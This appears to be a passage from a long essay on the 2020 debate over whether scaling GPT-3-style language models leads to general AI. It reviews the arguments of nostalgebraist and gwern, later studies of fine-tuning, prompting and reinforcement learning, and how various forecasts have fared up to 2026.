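None of the early comparisons between GPT-3 and fine-tuned models held both the model and the data constant. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues did this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either put a set of documents in the model's prompt or fine-tuned the model on them, then asked it questions whose answers followed from the documents but did not appear there word for word. They invented the facts in the documents, so the model could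 not have learned them in earlier training.

In one test, the documents named fictional celebrities and then described them, for example as the director of a certain film. The model had to supply the name when given the description. With the whole dataset in the prompt, it answered almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero because it always chose names that had appeared as answers during training. Prompting also did better on a larger set of facts about made-up animals and objects, but by a smaller margin, and some of the inferences were hard for both methods.

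The gap closed when the researchers used prompting to improve the training data. They had a model read the documents and write rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions, which they added to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning on this larger set often did better than prompting. The comparison is not entirely neutral, since the prompted model had already gone through instruction training. It also concerns new facts, while nostalgebraist was interested in abilities a model already had. Even so, it shows a limit of his method, because someone who had only fine-tuned the model would have concluded that it could not reverse a simple statement, when it could easily do so with the statement in its prompt.

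Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) reported results more favourable to fine-tuning in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They tested 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, on artificial languages whose sentences are strings of symbols that follow a hidden grammar. Each model received up to 1,024 correct strings, either as training data or in its prompt, with no instructions. To pass, it had to give new correct strings a higher probability than strings with small errors.

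Fine-tuning was better at recognising new strings from the same language, though a few models came close with prompting alone. On a different language, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only if its grammar was close to that of the first. Ghosh and colleagues blamed the conflicting results of earlier studies largely on unequal conditions. Some studies had given one method more examples or a larger model, and others had stopped fine-tuning after a single pass through the data.

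Their finding most relevant to the 2020 dispute is that larger models were better at learning from a prompt but no better after fine-tuning. This is consistent with both Brown and colleagues' claim that larger models make better use of examples and nostalgebraist's warning that a rising few-shot curve may partly measure how well a model uses prompts. However, the models were all much smaller than GPT-3, and the task used a grammar of meaningless symbols, so it didn't involve the knowledge of the world that a larger model might bring to a real task.

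Most people who build products rely on prompting rather than fine-tuning, regardless of which does better in controlled experiments. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, drew on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 detailed case studies. It found that about 70% relied on prompting existing models, which the suppliers had already fine-tuned, and did no further training of their own.

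## What GPT-3 implied about general AI

Almost all LessWrong readers who cared about SuperGLUE did so because they wanted to know whether larger versions of the same network could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most of what people can do with their minds. They argued about this mostly in passing in the 2020 thread. nostalgebraist set out the argument in more detail in a 2021 essay, which he drafted in July and published unfinished in November, warning that he no longer endorsed all of it.

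### Four steps from text prediction to general AI

He said that gwern and others had made roughly this argument:

1. Loss will keep falling. More compute and more text are enough to lower it, without any new ideas except perhaps in hardware, so somebody will do it.
2. Loss may fall all the way to the intrinsic entropy of text, the randomness that remains once a model has found every pattern, however hard.
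3. A model that had found every pattern would have a large fraction of all human abilities.
4. Ability rises fast enough, as loss falls, to matter.

The third step takes the pretraining thesis to its limit. The world's text includes textbooks on advanced mathematics, so a model that couldn't write one would have a higher loss. So would a model that couldn't invent a debate between leading economists, each with a distinct intellect and biases. On the second step, nostalgebraist thought there was little evidence either way, because loss might level off once only the hardest patterns were left. But the step is only that loss could keep falling, and he accepted the first three steps while rejecting the fourth.

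The argument depends mainly on that step because the other three describe what a model could do in the limit, not how quickly it improves with more compute. A company can buy ten times the compute if that makes a model noticeably smarter, but nobody will ever buy a hundred successive tenfold increases. nostalgebraist also imagined a case where loss falls as predicted but most of the abilities people care about appear only when it is very close to the entropy of text. The difference in loss might then be too small to distinguish from noise without a vastly larger test set.

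The scaling laws can't show whether scaling would lead to general AI. On the line that Brown and colleagues fitted, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 10%, but the formula doesn't show how much of that improvement is in reasoning. The enthusiasts relied instead on the observation that GPT-3 seemed meaningfully smarter than GPT-2. nostalgebraist thought the usual form of their argument depended entirely on this premise. In his view, general AI from scaling was a real concern if the premise was true, but if it was false, the argument remained unresolved until more evidence came in. Few-shot scores mattered so much to both sides because they were the main published evidence on whether GPT-3 was meaningfully smarter.

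### Removing noise

nostalgebraist believed that most of the recent advance in language processing had happened in the smallest of the new models, such as BERT-Base and the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Larger models made the same strengths more reliable and easier to use. He called this "de-noising", and he didn't think it added any fundamentally new strength.

His explanation was that the loss penalises the worst predictions most, because the loss on a token is a convex function of the probability the model gave it. Raising that probability from 1% to 2% reduces the loss by 0.69 nats, but raising it from 50% to 51% reduces it by only 0.02. A network with spare capacity therefore gains most by improving at whatever it does worst. As it grows, it should become passable at everything as early as possible, long before it is excellent at anything. He expected a much smaller model to be "sort-of-decent-I-guess"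 at anything GPT-3 did well.

The theory leaves out how often each kind of prediction comes up and how much capacity a network needs to improve at it. gwern described networks as "lazy", memorising before they reason, which would mean some abilities could stay near zero for a long time and then appear. nostalgebraist knew of one such case, GPT-3's arithmetic. Before publishing, he added a note that early BIG-Bench results included two more, both improving suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

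His other evidence came from running a Tumblr bot, which by then had written more than 80,000 posts. He had moved it from a model with 774 million parameters to ones with 1.5, 2.7 and 6.1 billion. He could barely notice a difference after each change, and he couldn't name anything the bot had learned from any of them. Across the whole range it did seem a little smarter, in that it made sense for longer.

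GPT-3 eventually stopped making sense too. One sample that nostalgebraist reproduced starts as a near-copy of the Wikipedia article on the sixth Harry Potter film. It then moves into an invented plot in which the headmaster, Dumbledore, is killed and later turns up in a hospital wing, and it ends as a cheerful review of the movie. Nostalgebraist predicted that GPT-4 would still bring Dumbledore back from the dead, but a little less often.

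He compared this to a Fourier series, which approximates a square wave (a line that jumps between two levels) by adding up smooth waves. Adding more waves shrinks the error towards zero at any fixed point away from the jump. But close to the jump, the sum still overshoots by about 9% of the jump's height, no matter how many waves it includes. He thought that larger models similarly make any particular mistake less often, but fail just as badly when they do fail.

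gwern had tried to measure the improvement by counting how many generated poems he had to read to find one worth showing. It took a few hundred with the smallest GPT-2, 50 to 100 with the largest, and about five with GPT-3. nostalgebraist thought this missed the character of the failures. A student who gets half of a maths test wrong may simply know half the techniques. A language model may be able to do every problem but fail at random, or fail when a question says "solve for X" and succeed when it says "find X". It may also be playing a weak student, and repeat its first slip to stay in character. So he didn't think a better ratio showed the growth in understanding that it would show in a person.

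### Why reliability matters on long tasks

janus, who claimed membership of the enthusiasts' camp, agreed that the fourth step was a crux. But janus expected sudden jumps in what models could do, and did not think these had to come from sudden jumps in accuracy at a single step. As with answers several tokens long, the chances of success at each step, p, multiply together. For a task of 100 steps:

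| Accuracy at each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

nostalgebraist granted that something like this had to happen for tasks with many steps. He wondered whether it also explained the jump in arithmetic, since a network might work through a sum in stages, one layer after another.

The point weakens his position more than he acknowledged. He had said that larger models run longer before failing. If each step has the same probability p of being correct, the average number of steps up to and including the first error is 1/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length of job a model can typically finish. One bad step can ruin a proof or a computer program, so less noise can make a useless model useful for that kind of work.

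### The forecast of banality

nostalgebraist considered himself neither an enthusiast nor a sceptic. He was annoyed with people who shrugged at a simple recipe that kept improving models with "eerie, physics-like regularity". He expected the larger models of the future to be "highly impactful, but banal". They would probably automate every routine language task that one could almost imagine automating with GPT-3, and people would make wonderful things with them. But they would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, or really in any way that GPT-2 was not.

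His most specific prediction was about abstract reasoning. He predicted that it would become easier to get text that sounded like the product of abstract reasoning, but that models would remain weak at such reasoning relative to their other abilities, and that "little will come of it". He accepted that language models might one day be parts of an AGI.

gwern's view of that last possibility was not so different. In his 2020 essay, gwern called GPT an old design with known flaws, far from an ideal transformer. He expected large models trained on raw data to be vital components that researchers could plug into other systems, to give them an understanding of language and the world. He thought a lack of such understanding had been holding back robotics and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Both men could imagine a language model inside a more general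 system, but they disagreed about how much of the intelligence it would supply.

### The probabilities people gave in 2020

A few commenters under the original nostalgebraist post gave numbers. The last column of the table shows how far each change multiplied the odds.

| Belief | Before the paper | After it | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models can be scaled up | 60% | 90% | 6 times |
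| Some sort of transformative AI is within five years | 20% | 30% | 1.7 times |
| Scaling current techniques will lead to superintelligence | Under 30% | Over 60% | More than 3.5 times |
| Merely scaling existing architectures will lead to AGI | Not given | About 10% | – |

The first two rows come from the commenter who hadn't quite believed in scaling "deep down". The commenter took GPT-3 as strong evidence that scaling worked, but as weak evidence that it would soon lead to transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. That is close to accepting nostalgebraist's first step and staying unsure of his fourth. The five-year forecast ended in mid-2025, when hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots but no AI had changed the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. The commenter had put the chance of no transformative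 AI by then at 70%.

The commenter who gave 10% was relying on a general sense that one shouldn't be too sure, without a detailed theory. When asked what to build to make an AGI right away, the commenter proposed combining GPT-3 with reinforcement learning, perhaps taking the rewards from chats with human users, and added that a company like Facebook had millions of people who would talk to its chatbot for free. OpenAI later turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT in roughly this way, although it paid people to do most of the rating. The AI startup founder who had asked the question would have bet on theories from neuroscience.

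The third row is from dmtea, who had also called GPT-3 the first "proto-AGI". dmtea had tried many ways of getting GPT-2 to do arithmetic, and all had failed. GPT-3's success at it and the jumps dxu had listed changed dmtea's mind. dmtea then made a prediction that was easier to test, that a model 10 to 100 times bigger would "almost certainly" use calculus, trigonometry and derivations as a person does, given a few examples.

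This forecast turned out well. In OpenAI's 2023 report, GPT-4 scored 4 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement calculus exam, which American students take at the end of school, while GPT-3.5 scored 1. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's size, so nobody outside the company can check the forecast's claim about parameters. Another of dmtea's forecasts, about timing, did very badly. In July 2020 dmtea gave a 70% chance that a "singularity", a runaway transformation by technology, was less than a year away, and thought it might include a mass switch to blockchain finance.

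In his Slate Star Codex post of 10 June 2020, Scott Alexander declined to give a number. He wrote that gwern and nostalgebraist disagreed strongly about the implications of GPT-3, and that he didn't know enough to settle it. He pointed out that both had done a lot with GPT-2. gwern had got it to write poetry, compose music and play a sort of chess, and nostalgebraist had built his bot. Alexander agreed with nostalgebraist that GPT-3 was the same thing but bigger, but he didn't treat that as a complaint, since OpenAI's researchers had set out to test what happens when such networks grow.

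### Surprise or continued trend

The question came up again in late 2021, around a debate between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on AI alignment. Christiano expected AI to advance along fairly smooth trends, and Yudkowsky expected abrupt jumps. Christiano thought GPT-3 fitted his view much better than Yudkowsky's. He also said, as dxu had in 2020, that nobody could tell who had been wrong unless people stated predictions in advance, and he pressed Yudkowsky to make some.

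Others in these discussions disagreed about what would count as a jump. One called GPT-3 almost a textbook case of continuous progress, because OpenAI's researchers had noticed a law, tested whether it held at a larger size, and found that it did. gwern responded somewhat heatedly to this kind of argument. He said GPT-3's impact came from establishing that the trend continued, when many researchers had written off simple scaling, and had nothing to do with its perplexity on the Penn Tree Bank. He also rejected the idea that OpenAI had created the impact through marketing, since at first it had released a paper without even tweeting about it.

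GPT-3 could have continued a trend and still surprised people who expected the trend to stop. Either way, the continued trend in loss supports only the first of nostalgebraist's four steps.

### gwern's forecasts

gwern reviewed the dispute two years after the paper, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. The curves had not bent, he wrote, and "it is still May 2020". He had once been keen on programs that search automatically for better network designs, and now thought that work had been a waste of compute compared with enlarging a standard model. He then made a long list of forecasts for the next two years and later annotated many of them.

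| Forecast in May 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Letting models reason in an "inner monologue", and training them on their own output, will keep producing striking gains | Right. His 2025 note adds that the end was still not in sight |
| The big companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to powerful models | Wrong, and by his own account the most important mistake |
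| Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, will remain the largest dense transformer (one that uses every parameter for every token) | Right among models of disclosed size over the next two years |
| The largest vision models will stop being fooled by images altered to mislead them | Not proven. Researchers mostly dropped the question |
| Models will be able to keep learning during use without special techniques | Supported by research, in his view, but not used in practice |
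| A successor to Gato, DeepMind's general-purpose agent, may generalise remarkably | Unknown. Google moved the effort to its chatbot models |
| Automated theorem proving may be close to a sudden takeoff | Right. Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad |

The biggest forecasting miss was ChatGPT. gwern wrote afterwards that nobody, inside OpenAI or out, had realised how popular a somewhat improved InstructGPT with a convenient web page would be. ChatGPT's launch panicked the large companies into releasing their own models. OpenAI's API had caught nostalgebraist off guard in much the same way. Both writers failed to predict what people would want to do with language models, though they disagreed about the models' abilities.

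The forecast about PaLM also scales back gwern's 2020 hopes for models with trillions of parameters, in response to DeepMind's Chinchilla results. nostalgebraist drew a similar lesson in July 2022 in *chinchilla's wild implications*, where he argued that data, rather than model size, now limited language models. He also worried that nobody seemed to know how much usable text was left. This cast some doubt on the first of the four steps, which he had accepted a year earlier.

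### Kokotajlo's forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo went on to make forecasting his career. In *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), he predicted the coming years one at a time. Readers who graded his entry for 2022 found mixed results. He had written that GPT-3 would be obsolete and that the big laboratories would have giant models trained on images and video as well as text. At the time of grading, a descendant of GPT-3 was still the best model available through an API, and the giant models hadn't arrived. He was right that people would combine many prompted models into what he called bureaucracies. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy at expert level in 2025, but a system from Meta roughly reached that level in November 2022.

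In April 2025 he and several co-authors, including Scott Alexander, published the scenario *AI 2027*, about AI that takes over AI research. In November 2026 the group behind it, the AI Futures Project, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the forecast depends a good deal on that estimate being right.

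### How the forecast of banality fared

nostalgebraist was right about the routine work. Models now draft, translate, summarise and sort text on an enormous scale. He was wrong about abstract reasoning, where he had been most specific.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on the revised version, including the last problem that no AI had solved. Models have also solved open problems. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and that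 nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In December, another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reported that the main result is proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Lean matters here because nostalgebraist had predicted that language models would produce text that only sounds like reasoning. Lean, a proof checker, rejects a proof if any step fails, however convincing it sounds.

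His forecast has a partly convincing defence. In 2021 a "larger language model" meant a network trained to predict text, and the systems that produced these proofs had a great deal of further training, much of it by reinforcement learning. One could therefore say that his forecast about plain language models was never tested, and that he had left room for such models as parts of something smarter. But he put no limit on how people would train the larger language models of the future, and in the same essay he recommended putting a language model inside a system that learns from rewards, to find out what the model had learned. The defence still raises the question of how much of the progress since 2020 came from scale.

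### How much of the progress was scale

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), gives a reasonable estimate of how much better methods have improved pretraining. It compared more than 200 results from models built between 2012 and 2023 and found that better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of text prediction about every eight months. Growth in compute still contributed more to the overall improvement. The estimate covers prediction, not reasoning, and its data end before the main change in how developers train models.

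Parameter count alone has turned out to be a poor explanation of a language model's performance. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, is less than a twentieth of GPT-3's size, but it scored 66.6% on the exam questions in MMLU, where GPT-3 had scored 43.9%. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, using a little over twice as much compute as GPT-3 took. Most of the improvement came from more text, better-chosen text and four years of refinements, though nobody outside Meta can say how much each contributed.

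Step-by-step reasoning shows why a clean division is impossible. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave PaLM school maths problems, using prompts whose solved examples contained either only the answers or the working as well.

| Size of PaLM | Answers only | With working |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
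| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The score rises by 52 points from the top left to the bottom right. Scale alone adds 13 points, and the new kind of prompt alone, at the small size, lowers the score by about one. The other 40 points appear only when a large model also writes out its working, and the numbers don't favour crediting them to scale over the method, or the reverse.

By 2025 the contribution of reinforcement learning was easier to see, because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published results for one model before and after it. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers rewarded a pretrained model mainly for reaching correct final answers, without showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. This stage used only about 4% as much processor time as pretraining. OpenAI's results from the same year showed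 a similar pattern. GPT-4.5, then its largest model, solved 36.7% of the same AIME problems, compared with 9.3% for the earlier GPT-4o, so a larger pretrained model did help. But o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, solved 87.3%. Being able to run Python code raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini on the 2025 AIME from 92.7% to 99.5%.

People who see all this as more scaling can point out that the new methods also depend on compute. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it published graphs showing that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning and for thinking about each question. The ideas were also fairly old. In his 2022 review, gwern wrote that it was painful to reread papers by researchers who had the right idea but lacked the data and compute to make it work. On that view, researchers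 usually have the ideas before they have the hardware to make them work.

Some evidence also suggests that pretraining supplies most of the ability. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, let models try each problem many times. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original pretrained models solved more of the problems when given enough attempts, often hundreds. The training seems to have mostly made good solutions more likely and added few new ones. This is close to nostalgebraist's "de-noising", except that the result was far from banal. However, some of the pretrained models' extra successes may be lucky guesses, and the experiments used much smaller models than the ones that settled open problems in 2026.

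The opposing view is that these methods were the missing ideas. nostalgebraist had complained that pretraining gives a model no reason to be right, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards it for being right. This reward is like the food at the end of his maze, except that it is used to train the model as well as to test it. DeepSeek's results are hard to explain as simply more of the same training, since 4% more processor time more than quadrupled the score. On the line fitted to GPT-3's family, 4% more compute would have lowered the loss by about 0.2%.

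The second view fits the 2020 dispute better, because its participants mostly discussed pretraining ever larger networks on text. gwern's strong scaling hypothesis was broader, but it too relied on size and varied data to bring out sophisticated behaviour. That happened to a considerable degree, and the later methods did little for small models until developers had good pretrained networks to apply them to. The two probabilities about scaling in the 2020 thread are hard to grade for the same reason. "Existing architectures" have done far better than 10% would suggest, since the leading models still descend from the transformer. If "current techniques" meant only next-token prediction on more text with more parameters, developers had stopped building leading models that way alone well before the results of 2026.
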